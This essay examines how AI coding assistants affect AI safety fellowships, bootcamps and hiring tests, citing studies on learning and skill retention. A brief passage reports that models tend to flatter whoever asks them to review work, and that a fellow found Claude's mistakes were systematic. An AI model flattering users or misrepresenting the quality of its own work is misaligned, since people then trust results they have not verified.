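The reply also doesn't help people who can't find 20 hours. One reader of Nanda's guide liked it but probably wouldn't apply because they were busy with children. Paying applicants would help some of these people. MATS pays for work tests in its separate residency program, but only once it has a shortlist. At $30 an hour, paying all 300 people in the example would cost $144,000.

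A shorter task is a more practical compromise. Astra gave yeedrag a research topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. This includes much of Nanda's test, though the applicant doesn't choose the problem. AI assistance makes such a short test more feasible, since applicants who had to program by hand would have little time left for research.

### BlueDot Impact's advice to learners

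In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact tells people doing a 30-hour research sprint to have AI write all their code and not to feel guilty about it. "Vibe-coding" means describing what a program should do and letting AI write it.

Its first reason is that 30 hours isn't long enough to learn both engineering and research, so learners should decide which skill they want. In a research sprint, that should be research taste, which develops through many rounds of choosing an experiment and being surprised by the result. If each round takes an hour of thought and four hours of programming, a learner can complete six rounds in a sprint. If AI cuts the programming to half an hour, there is time for 20.

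The second reason is that learners who spend less time on code have more time to go deeper into the research and to write up their results, and the write-up is how they get feedback and their next opportunity. The third is that coding with AI is a skill worth practising, because models will always be faster at coding than people and the most productive safety researchers already use them.

The second reason is the most convincing. Nanda would agree with the first about using AI, but not about what a sprint can teach. He thinks research taste takes months to develop, and he tells beginners to start with skills that give feedback within hours or days, such as writing and debugging experiments. Twenty rounds should still make a learner better at interpreting results, but probably won't produce much taste.

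On the third reason, BlueDot Impact gives no evidence about productive researchers, but Nanda has some. He was struck by how much better his MATS fellows had become within six months, and attributed much of the improvement to better language models. This is a supervisor's impression, and he may also have become better at choosing and supervising people. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that newcomers who don't use language models are making a mistake, but that they need to understand where the models are strong and weak.

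BlueDot Impact concedes that there is "a time and a place" for writing all one's own code and understanding every line. It doesn't say when, but Nanda does. For exercises like ARENA's, he tells learners to write the code themselves and use a chatbot only as a tutor, because the aim is to learn rather than to finish. For research, he wants them to make AI a central part of how they program. A single course could apply the first rule to its exercises and the second to its final project.

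### Asking the model about its own code

BlueDot Impact acknowledges that AI-written code may not run the experiment the learner had in mind. It advises learners to ask the same model to summarise the code, then keep questioning it until they are confident the code is right. This catches some mistakes, but it isn't enough to check an experiment.

A learner might want to know whether a language model's internal activity reveals if a statement is true. The learner has 250 statements, each worded in four ways, for a total of 1,000 sentences. An AI assistant writes a program that trains a simple classifier on 800 randomly chosen sentences and tests it on the other 200. The reported accuracy is 94%.

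The learner asks whether the program tests the classifier on sentences it hasn't seen, and the assistant correctly says yes. That honest answer can still leave a beginner confident and wrong, because over 99% of the test sentences have at least one rewording among the training sentences. The classifier could have memorized 250 answers without learning anything about truth. To discover this, the learner needs to ask whether the same statement can appear in both sets, and someone who knows to ask that hardly needs the summary.

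The learner can check this without reading any code. They can ask the assistant to label each of the 250 statements true or false at random, give all four wordings of a statement the same label, and run the program again. The labels no longer depend on truth, so a sound experiment should score about 50%. If this one scores 90%, the classifier has memorized statements from training and is being tested on other wordings of them. Keeping all four wordings of a statement in the same set fixes this. A check whose right answer is known in advance is better evidence than a conversation, and AI makes such checks easy to run.

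The assistant may also be wrong about its own work, and people can be slow to notice. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 recalls realising only quite late in the program that the problems with Claude's work were consistent, not flukes. If a full-time fellow took most of three months to notice this, a beginner is unlikely to notice it in 30 hours. The fellow now plans to have Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's work.

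Nanda also suggests asking a second model to review the work and telling it that somebody else did it, since models tend to flatter the person asking. He doesn't rely on this, and warns that asking a model to attack one's arguments probably won't work. If AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends recoding it by hand before writing up the results. That is stricter than BlueDot Impact's advice, and a learner with 30 hours would have time to do it only for the main result. But BlueDot Impact also urges learners to share their projects, and a result others will read deserves at least one check that doesn't depend on trusting the model.

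## The case for grading work done with an assistant

Nanda lets applicants use AI and judges the research they produce. Some employers go further and treat directing an assistant as a skill that they want candidates to demonstrate. Canva, for example, replaced its computer-science interview round with one that requires AI. Newton writes in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that Canva made the change because almost half of its frontend and backend engineers used AI coding tools every day, while candidates had to work without them. AI tools also solved Canva's old questions in seconds.

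Canva therefore wrote bigger and vaguer questions. A candidate might have to build a control system for takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. An assistant can produce a version immediately, but somebody has to decide whether a plane low on fuel should land before the others. Interviewers look at how candidates break the problem down, what they give to the AI, and whether they find and fix the faults in its code.

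In Canva's pilot, candidates with little AI experience often struggled even though they could program. Newton says this was because they lacked the judgement to guide the assistant or notice its poor suggestions. If so, a test of programming alone would miss something Canva needs. But Newton gives no figures, and these candidates may simply have been new to the tools, which a few weeks on the job would fix.

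Jane Street, a trading firm where most engineers use language models every day, is more cautious. It began trying out interview rounds with language models in summer 2026, but only for campus candidates, and most rounds still don't allow the models, according to the firm's *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*. The firm wants people with great instincts for building software and doesn't think it needs a language model to find them.

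Jane Street is right if using AI well mostly takes general judgement, which an unaided interview can also reveal. But *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work in which Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities are partly separate, which would give an employer reason to measure both.

### The MATS applied AI assessment

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that MATS considered dropping its CodeSignal coding test, or giving it less weight, while planning its autumn 2026 round. One applicant to that round said their coding test, which MATS called the "applied AI assessment", lasted about 90 minutes and came with an AI assistant. The applicant mainly had to write evaluations of a language model's output, which is much closer to safety research than the usual algorithm puzzles.

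The applicant scored 435 out of 600, which was near the bottom judging by comments on Reddit, but still got a place in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. The applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant so weak that they spent much of the time struggling.

This is the account of one person with no machine-learning experience on their CV, and others may have found the assistant adequate. But a weak assistant would be a problem for any test of this kind. Someone who normally gives whole tasks to a strong model has to discover during the timed test that this one can manage only small steps. Their score then partly measures how quickly they adapt to a bad tool, even though the researchers they hope to join use good ones.

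Test designers sometimes limit an assistant on purpose. CodeSignal, for example, builds guardrails into its assistant, Cosmo, so that it doesn't simply give the answer. According to CodeSignal's help page, the version used to test work with a coding copilot runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The MATS applicant doesn't say which assistant the test used. A limited assistant leaves more for the applicant to do but makes the test less like the job.

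### Meta's AI-enabled interview

Meta's new interview gives candidates an assistant because, according to an internal post, doing so is "more representative of the developer environment" they will work in and "makes LLM-based cheating less effective". TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews* quotes the post, which 404 Media verified.

Google began rolling out its AI-assisted coding interview in October 2025. According to Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), the interview replaced one of the two onsite coding rounds, and candidates still do the other without AI.

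Nanda gives the same reason, that the test should resemble the job. The argument about cheating is that a candidate gains little by secretly consulting a model if every candidate is given one. The gain depends on the assistant Meta supplies, since a candidate who secretly used a much better model would still have an advantage. An employer that weakens its assistant to keep the test difficult therefore gives candidates more reason to cheat. The post's argument also doesn't apply to the other coding round, where a hidden model is as useful as before.

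Meta grades candidates on whether they understand the code and make sensible decisions. One of its engineering managers told IGotAnOffer, an interview-preparation company, that using the assistant is optional and that candidates are "not evaluated on how often you use it". A candidate who solved the problem without the assistant could therefore do well at Meta, but wouldn't show what Canva's interview is meant to test.

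### One test in two parts

An assisted score of 80 could come from a strong programmer who uses AI clumsily or a weak programmer who uses it very well. A mentor would want to know which, because the two need different help. This is the main argument for measuring assisted and unaided skill separately.

CodePath, which teaches computing, grades work done with an assistant in the entrance test for a course on contributing to open-source software. The *AI301 Readiness Assessment Candidate Guide* describes a 90-minute test with two questions. For the first, worth 50 points, applicants fix a bug in a financial web application, perhaps in programming languages they have never used, and may use any AI tool. For the second, worth 75 points, they must write a prompt for an AI tool without using AI.

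One reason to ban AI even from the question about directing AI is that models can write prompts too. In CodePath's example, the prompt must make a model extract a customer's name, order number, problem and callback time from a voicemail. A callback time counts only if it includes a month and a day, so the model must return "INVALID" for "Friday the 23rd after 3pm". An applicant who doesn't spell this out will lose marks when CodePath runs the prompt on its test cases.

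CodePath then adds the two scores together, so a high score on one can partly make up for a low score on the other. The pass mark is 60% of 125 points, or 75. An applicant who writes a perfect prompt passes without fixing any of the bug, while one who fixes it completely still needs 25 points for the prompt. If both skills are essential, each needs its own pass mark.

Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, encourages engineers to code with AI and asks them to be open about it. It still holds one interview with a "very simple problem" and no AI, to check that candidates can do basic programming on their own. A problem that easy can only identify people who can't program at all, and Sonar can use the assisted work to choose among the rest. But someone can pass the interview and still miss a subtle fault in an experiment.

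### From the first prompt to the final score

Assessors who supply the assistant can usually record how an applicant used it. Suppose a fellowship gives applicants 200 replies from a customer-service chatbot, 20 of which promise a refund, and asks for a program that flags every reply that does.

The record starts with the prompts. One applicant types "find the refund promises", while another pastes in three borderline replies and explains how to treat each. Running the prompt, as CodePath does, is the most objective way to score it, but this works only when the prompt is the finished product. Otherwise, people can mark prompts against a rubric. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), three research assistants marked programming students' prompts for six components, such as a description of the problem and of what the student found difficult. Their agreement was 0.86, where 0 is chance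 and 1 is perfect.

The students never saw that rubric, and brief instruction improved their prompts. This is good news for teaching but a problem for selection, because applicants who learn what earns marks can add it to their prompts whether or not it helps. A rubric can also undervalue an expert who writes a one-line prompt because they intend to read all the code anyway.

Reviewers can next look at the applicant's edits. Suppose the assistant's program searches for the word "refund". The first applicant accepts it, while the second changes it because "we'll send your money back" also promises a refund. Codility's *AI coding assessments with the real Claude Code and Codex* advertises a replay that shows reviewers what candidates asked for, accepted and fixed. Reviewers still have to interpret the replay, because an applicant who changes nothing may be careless or may have asked so precisely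 that nothing needed changing.

An applicant's checks are harder to record. Assessors can count how often the applicant ran the program on replies whose correct labels they knew, or they can plant a fault and see who finds it. The count misses checks done by reading, and an applicant who knows about it can raise it by running pointless tests. A planted fault gives better evidence, but only about whether applicants catch faults of that kind.

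The *final result* is the easiest to score, but the score can be badly misleading. A program that flags nothing classifies 180 of the 200 replies correctly, or 90%. One that finds 16 of the 20 promises and wrongly flags 10 other replies gets 186 right, or 93%. The first program is useless, yet it scores only three points lower. Counting missed promises and false alarms separately would show the difference.

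Even a well-designed score may mostly measure the model's ability rather than the applicant's. The World Bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world* describes how its Development Impact department tried AI tools on an old coding test for research assistants. Claude Code, which could run its code and correct the errors, scored 80% in one statistical language and 81% in another. Copilot, which couldn't, scored 55.5% and 48.9%, about as well as a median applicant. The agents lost marks partly because they skipped steps that a careful researcher would take with unfamiliar data, such as looking for outliers. In its next recruitment round, the department will collect applicants' chat transcripts and add a "human-in-the-loop score".

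### How far to trust the transcript

That score may be hard to get right. *Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, Du and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find recurring habits in records of people coding with AI and to rate each person on them from 1 to 5. Two experienced tutors then rated ten student sessions on ten of these habits. They gave the same rating only 43% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.447. Each tutor agreed even less with the model, at 0.225 and 0.340. Ten sessions is a tiny sample, but an applicant's score shouldn't depend this much on who reads the transcript.

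The ratings also predicted little about how well a session went. Across 2,774 sessions by professional developers, past success explained about 6% of the variation, and adding the ratings raised this to about 10%. Some patterns would also mislead an assessor. Developers who gave the agent diagnostic evidence tended to have worse sessions, probably because people supply such evidence when something has already gone wrong, so an assessor who marked applicants down for it would be penalising them for debugging. Ikram and colleagues warn against using these ratings to grade students or evaluate employees without further validation.

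Codility shows the record of AI use to a human reviewer and doesn't score it automatically. That avoids the model's errors, but reviewers could still have the same problems as the two tutors, who were also human. A transcript is probably more useful for deciding what to ask an applicant than for producing a score.

People may also behave differently when they know someone will read their prompts. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI working alone was 85% accurate and some workers did better than that with its help. Making workers' reliance on the AI visible reduced the number who beat its accuracy by a quarter. An applicant may likewise avoid asking a basic question because it would look bad in the log, and then get stuck. Meta tells candidates that it doesn't count how often they use AI, which should help if they believe it.

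### Defending the work

Employers can also let applicants use AI and then question them about what they submit. Datadog tells applicants to expect live questions about their take-home work, and Sonar expects its applicants to explain the logic and trade-offs of their code and to debug it on request.

An interviewer can ask candidates to explain their code, then predict its behavior, then change it. The interviewer could first ask Ines and Karl, whose programs compared two language models, how their programs calculate the percentages. Karl might be able to answer using a summary from the assistant. The interviewer could then ask what happens to the percentage if a model fails to reply, and finally ask for a version that reports failures separately. Ines could write this in a few minutes, and the interviewer would see Karl struggle without having to establish who wrote the code.

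In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used follow-up questions to examine 247 students on an operating systems course who were allowed to use AI for their programs. An AI examiner read each student's code and asked three questions about particular lines, in a typed conversation of up to 16 minutes. Good answers led to harder questions. A second model graded the conversation without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without seeing the conversation.

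When students could use AI, the quality of their code did not predict how well they could explain it. The correlation between the two grades was −0.07 among the 216 students with usable results on the final exercise. The conversation grade did correlate with students' overall degree marks (0.42, among the 214 whose marks were available).

One student submitted code that strongly appeared to be machine-generated, but explained a six-stage process to the examiner and scored 92. Another couldn't explain a command that ends a loop in their own program, claimed the loop kept running, and then said they hadn't written that line. That student still scored 69, which seems generous.

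Sarne and colleagues haven't compared these grades with those of human examiners. The link with degree marks is encouraging, but students who are good at written exams may do well in any typed exam, even if they don't understand their code. Failing to explain a program also doesn't prove that AI wrote it. Sarne and colleagues cite a study from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners struggled to explain their own programs, which had passed the tests. Their system therefore reports doubts about authorship to staff and leaves them out of the grade.

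The AI examiner cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average. At that price, questioning the 393 people who took MATS's research-taste test would cost about $540. Human interviewers would need about 105 hours to give each of them 16 minutes. However, Sarne's students took the exam in a recorded room, while an applicant typing at home could pass the questions to another model. A fellowship without exam rooms would probably do better to have people question shortlisted applicants by video.

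### Familiar tools and old prompts

Giving everyone the same assistant equalises access, but people who already know that assistant have an advantage. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, tried to separate what people contribute from what their tools contribute. They gave 93 workers tasks from their own occupations, paired them at random with one of five AI agents, and collected 386 results. They treated each result as a sum:

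score = agent's skill + worker's skill + noise

Because many workers used more than one agent, Shao and colleagues could estimate both kinds of skill. When everyone in a work test uses the same agent, the agent's skill doesn't affect the difference between their scores, so the formula attributes a ten-point gap between two applicants to their own skill and to luck. But the formula has no term for how well a person knows a particular agent. If the first applicant uses that agent every day and the second normally uses a different one, all ten points could come from familiarity.

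Shao and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.297 between workers' practical experience with language models and their estimated skill. This could reflect a skill people learn by practice or simple familiarity with the tools. The interface also seems to matter, since Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for non-programmers, ranked above Claude Code even though both used the same model. A fellowship could reduce the advantage of familiarity by letting applicants practise with the supplied assistant for an hour before the test. Canva avoids the problem by letting candidates bring their preferred tools and telling them in advance to practise, but this again favours candidates who can pay for better tools.

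Knowledge of prompting can also go out of date. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested techniques such as giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning on 218 Python tasks. With OpenAI's models, the benefit shrank or became a disadvantage between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though some techniques still helped the newer models in two other families. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) likewise warns that a good prompt for GPT-4o may not be good for GPT-5. All these models are now old, so a test that rewarded the right phrasing for any of them would be out of date too.

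Tests that reward saying exactly what one wants, or finding a fault, should stay useful longer than tests of prompting technique. Someone would still have to tell a better model that CodePath requires a month in every callback time. Jane Street could fairly reply, though, that it already looks for these instincts without AI.

The tests also keep changing. Newton expects Canva's interview may need refining within six months, and Jane Street won't describe its new rounds in detail because they could look different by then. MATS used a custom CodeSignal test for summer 2026, the applied AI assessment for autumn, and a longer coding task for the round after that. Frequent changes may be unavoidable, but they make it hard to learn whether a test works. By the time mentors have evaluated the fellows a test helped select, MATS may already be using a different one.

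## Whether learners retain less when an assistant writes the code

Course organizers can find out the effect of their rule on AI assistants much sooner than fellowship organizers can, because a short quiz is enough to test what learners remember. People who restrict assistants in courses expect learners to remember less when an assistant writes the code, while those who allow them think the loss is small or that the time saved outweighs it. ARENA used to advise restricting assistants but has moved towards allowing them.

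### What ARENA's learners build

At ARENA, learners write the central parts of each system themselves. The transformer they write follows the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In some of the newer exercises, they build attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features combined to produce an answer. According to *New ARENA material*, they write all the code for these graphs themselves before using a software library that makes them.

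In *How ARENA course material gets made*, someone who wrote many of the exercises describes replicating a published result, noting which ideas that required, and then trying to set exercises that each test only one of them. The writer also had ChatGPT produce basic helper functions, but only ones that learners wouldn't have to write. It makes sense for learners to divide the work the same way, writing the code that contains the idea by hand and usually leaving the code that draws the chart to an assistant.

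Earlier versions of ARENA recommended doing the exercises without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type. The reason was that learners need to work through details such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each word draw on others. In late February 2026, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote in *New ARENA material* that some of this reasoning still holds, but now leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

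This is advice to anyone who studies the material, not a rule for the bootcamp. ARENA states no rule on AI for either the exercises or the one-week final project in its call for applicants to the May 2026 bootcamp or its reports on the January and May cohorts, though staff may tell participants more in person. In the final project, participants move from exercises with known answers and tests to replicating a paper or pursuing a project. Nanda would have learners start coding with AI at that point, and BlueDot Impact also advises it for research sprints.

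One difficulty with McDougall's advice is that learners have to judge which exercises are worthwhile before they know the subject. But learners didn't write everything themselves under the old advice either. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant and teaching assistant recalls that the notebooks often contain far more than anyone can finish in a teaching day of about six hours, and that ARENA recommends skipping exercises or looking at the solution when time is short. Some learners who now ask an assistant for the answer would previously have looked at the provided solution.

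ARENA's own results can't show which advice is better. The 26 people who completed its May 2026 bootcamp rated their confidence before and after it. On average, their confidence in building a simple transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and their confidence in building one type of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. ARENA doesn't report any test of what participants could do unaided, or break down the results by how much they used AI.

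### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The most relevant experiment is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers two tasks in a Python library that none of them had used, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Shen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows program, and the main finding goes against Anthropic's commercial interest in selling a coding assistant.

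The library, Trio, is for asynchronous programming, in which a program can work on one task while waiting for another, such as a download, to finish. All the participants had used Python for over a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior" in its summary.

Everyone did a short warm-up without AI, then had 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Both groups had instructions, examples and web search. One group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete answer if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible, and participants knew that a quiz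 would follow.

Nobody could use AI during the quiz. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because they didn't want syntax errors to affect the scores.

Anthropic reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the unaided group would outscore a random person from the assisted group about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. So the assistant probably reduced learning, but it is uncertain by how much.

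People with the assistant were also only slightly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The assistant did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Still, the debugging gap is worrying if, as defenders of unaided work argue, researchers need to notice when an assistant's code is wrong.

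The group without AI reported learning more, and some participants in the AI group said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Averages hide how differently people used the assistant. From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of its users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
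|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

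The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group that had no assistant. These averages don't by themselves show that an assistant does no harm to people who ask it good questions.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The people who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers, and so would have done well under any rule. A fair comparison would be with similar people in the unaided group, rather than with all 26. The four who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored lowest, but perhaps they asked so often because they were already lost. The most impressive figure in the table, 86%, is also based on only two people.

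Even so, the seven who asked only about concepts are encouraging for course designers, if their way of working caused their scores. They made plenty of errors and fixed them without help, but took no longer than the average participant.

People who typed out the assistant's code by hand, as is commonly advised, took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better on the quiz. Making learners retype AI-written code is probably a waste of their time.

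### Better practice, worse exams

Shen and Tamkin measured what people could do once they no longer had the assistant. Many studies measure only what people produce while using AI, but one can improve while the other gets worse. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) compiles the experiments that tested people afterwards.

The largest single trial was in mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about a thousand high-school students practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints rather than solutions, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI.

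Students with the hint-giving version did even better in practice, by 127%, and their exam scores showed no detectable drop. This is the best evidence that a tutor-like assistant can avoid the harm, because the researchers decided which students got each version. It isn't proof, because a small drop could have gone undetected. The students also did no better on the exam than those who had practised alone.

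In another trial, Contractor and Reyes (2026) did find a benefit. They tested 211 people under supervision, and those who had been given an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after it was taken away. Most of that gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had it.

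Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite overall effect in trials with 1,222 participants. Assistance improved people's immediate results, but they then performed about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui (2025) used a much longer delay, giving 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

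Records from real learning platforms also suggest that people can learn less when they rely on AI, though these records can't establish cause. On one platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) found that students spent less time on problems AI could solve once ChatGPT was available. Their unsupervised scores rose, but their scores on supervised retention tests fell. Among competitive programmers, Yao (2026) found that signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement only when AI seemed to replace their own work rather than add to it.

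The obvious explanation for these mixed results is that learning depends on who does the thinking. It explains why the hint-giving tutor did no measurable harm, why asking for solutions did harm, and why one trial could find a gain and another a loss. But Fan cautions that no experiment has tested it directly. Researchers can randomly assign people a tool, but in these studies they let people decide how to use it. The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

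An assistant that tells people less doesn't necessarily help them learn more. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students who got specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who got only prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Revising an assignment isn't the same as learning from it, but a beginner who can't act on a question probably won't learn much from being asked it, so a tutor that only asks questions could be as useless as one that always gives the answer.

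An assistant may help most after the learner has tried the task. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI judged their attempts and guided them, and the participants improved by nearly one standard deviation. Empathic communication is very different from programming, but a programming course could easily copy the arrangement by having learners write a function before they ask the assistant what is wrong with it.

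### The errors people didn't make

The Trio experiment suggests that learners retain less with an assistant because they run into fewer errors. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had the assistant.

Some of those errors were typing mistakes, but fixing others taught the programmer something about Trio. To pause a program for a second, a programmer writes "await trio.sleep(1)". Without "await", Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, so the timer runs on without waiting and a warning appears. To fix this, the programmer has to understand that calling such a function only sets up the work and that "await" makes it happen. The quiz tested this kind of knowledge. Someone whose assistant put every "await" in the right place had no need to learn what it does to get the timer working.

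People with an assistant also get less practice at recalling what they've learned, which strengthens memory. Both tasks involved running several functions at once, so participants who worked out how to do this in the first task could practise recalling it in the second. Those who let the assistant write the code for the second task didn't have to recall anything. Participants who began by asking questions and then handed over the coding did badly on the quiz largely because they hadn't learned the second task's concepts.

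Participants who have an assistant write the code also make fewer decisions. When a record is missing, for example, someone must decide where the program should catch the error. In Trio, one failed job normally cancels the others running alongside it, so catching the error in the wrong place can lose the records that do exist. A participant who made this mistake and then wondered where the other records had gone would learn why the choice matters. If an assistant chooses correctly, the participant doesn't run into the problem or learn from it.

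Psychologists call obstacles like these "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down in practice but help them remember later. But not every difficulty helps. In a pilot with 20 programmers, many of those without AI got stuck on basic Python, such as formatting text, and only 60% finished in time. Shen and Tamkin therefore gave everyone hints with these basics in the main study. A course can likewise supply the fiddly code itself or let an assistant write it.

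### Writing attention under three rules

ARENA's old example, attention, shows what this means for one exercise. Take the sentence "the cat sat". For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To find out how relevant "the" is to "cat", it multiplies the query for "cat" by the key for "the", number by number, and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of the length of the lists, which stops the scores from growing too large. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols:

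output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query, and M is the mask. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so it must not use "sat" when it processes "cat". The mask adds 0 to the score of every word the model may use and minus infinity to the score of every later word.

Suppose "cat" has scores of 1 for "the", 2 for itself and 3 for "sat". Softmax raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With the mask in place, "the" gets 2.7 / 10.1, or 27%, "cat" gets 73% and "sat" gets 0%.

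A learner can easily get this slightly wrong. Manning's *Causal Attention* describes one correct method, which is to apply softmax first, then set the weights of later words to zero and rescale the rest. A learner who remembers "set them to zero" might zero the scores before softmax instead. But *e* to the power of 0 is 1, so "sat" now gets a weight of 1 / 11.1, or 9%. The program runs and the weights still add up to 1, but the model trains better than it should because it has access to a little of the answer.

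**Without AI**, the learner has to decide which numbers to multiply, which direction to apply softmax in and where the mask goes. arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch* explains that learners check their own version by loading GPT-2's published weights into it. If they mask with zero, the results won't match and they have to search for the cause. They might print the attention weights, see 9% where there should be 0%, and work out why the mask needs minus infinity. Somebody who has done this is unlikely to forget it. They could also spend an hour confused about the order of a matrix's dimensions and learn very little, although at ARENA a partner or a teaching assistant would usually help them sooner.

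Under an **explanations-only** rule, the assistant may explain what the mask is for or how softmax works, but may not write or correct the code. The learner still makes all the decisions and has to turn the idea into a program. They will probably make fewer mistakes, because a good explanation of the mask covers why it uses minus infinity instead of zero. This is close to what the seven programmers who asked about concepts did.

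The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. A learner who pastes in their code and asks why the results don't match GPT-2's gets an explanation, but the assistant has done all the debugging. The programmers who kept asking for that sort of help had the lowest scores in the Trio experiment. A better version of the rule would have learners write down their own guess before asking. The course could also provide a tutor that gives hints. Bastani and colleagues made theirs by changing the instructions and limits around an ordinary model, and ARENA's new website already has a sidebar where learners can ask a language model about the material. Learners could still use a different assistant in another window.

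In full delegation, the learner asks an agent to implement attention, and within a few minutes it writes code that passes the tests. The learner has practised giving instructions and perhaps reading code, but hasn't chosen where the mask goes or seen what happens when it is wrong.

They have saved most of a day, and they could use some of it to practise checking. lynx-cortex's *Causal mask* recommends changing the last word and seeing whether the results for the earlier words stay the same, a test it describes as much more convincing than reading the code. If "the cat ran" gives different numbers for "cat" than "the cat sat" does, the mask leaks. This test would expose the mistake with zero at once. It wouldn't reveal that someone had forgotten to divide by √d, but the comparison with GPT-2 would. However, learners who have never thought about the mask won't think of testing it.

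A course that lets learners delegate coding to an assistant therefore needs different exercises. It could give learners four implementations of attention, three of them subtly wrong, and have them identify the correct one. ARENA has begun to set similar problems, including one in which learners explain why an experiment failed.

Attention is still a good candidate for learners to write by hand. McDougall recommends the exercise on building a transformer as preparation for all the new material, so learners will repeatedly use what they understand about transformers. This exercise should easily meet McDougall's test of what is worthwhile, though many later ones might not.

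### From one hour to five weeks

ARENA differs from these experiments in ways that could make the effect of AI either smaller or larger. The Trio programmers received a flat $150 and had no reason to care about the library the next day. ARENA's participants have given up five weeks to learn, so more of them may ask the kinds of questions that were associated with high scores. They also use the same ideas over several days. Someone who has an assistant write the attention mechanism on Monday may need to understand it by Wednesday and catch up, or may be unable to follow Wednesday's exercises and delegate those too.

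However, ARENA's pace strongly tempts participants to delegate. Some May 2026 participants reported getting through only about half of the intended material in the interpretability week. Assistants are also far better now than GPT-4o, which answered questions in a chat window. A current agent can complete a whole notebook. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents leave people with even less to do.

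Better agents also save more time, which strengthens McDougall's argument. Saving two minutes out of 25 would be a poor reason to learn less, but if an agent saves four hours out of six, a learner could cover a second topic that day. None of these experiments compares knowing one topic thoroughly with knowing two less well.

They also don't compare AI with good human help. The programmers without AI had only the web and written instructions, whereas a pair at ARENA can ask someone who knows the material for help. That should make working without AI less frustrating than it was in the experiment, and probably more instructive.

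There is little evidence over longer periods. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues (2024) of 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill. Ten weeks is a realistic length for a bootcamp, but the finding is only a correlation, and students may have relied more on AI because they were already struggling.

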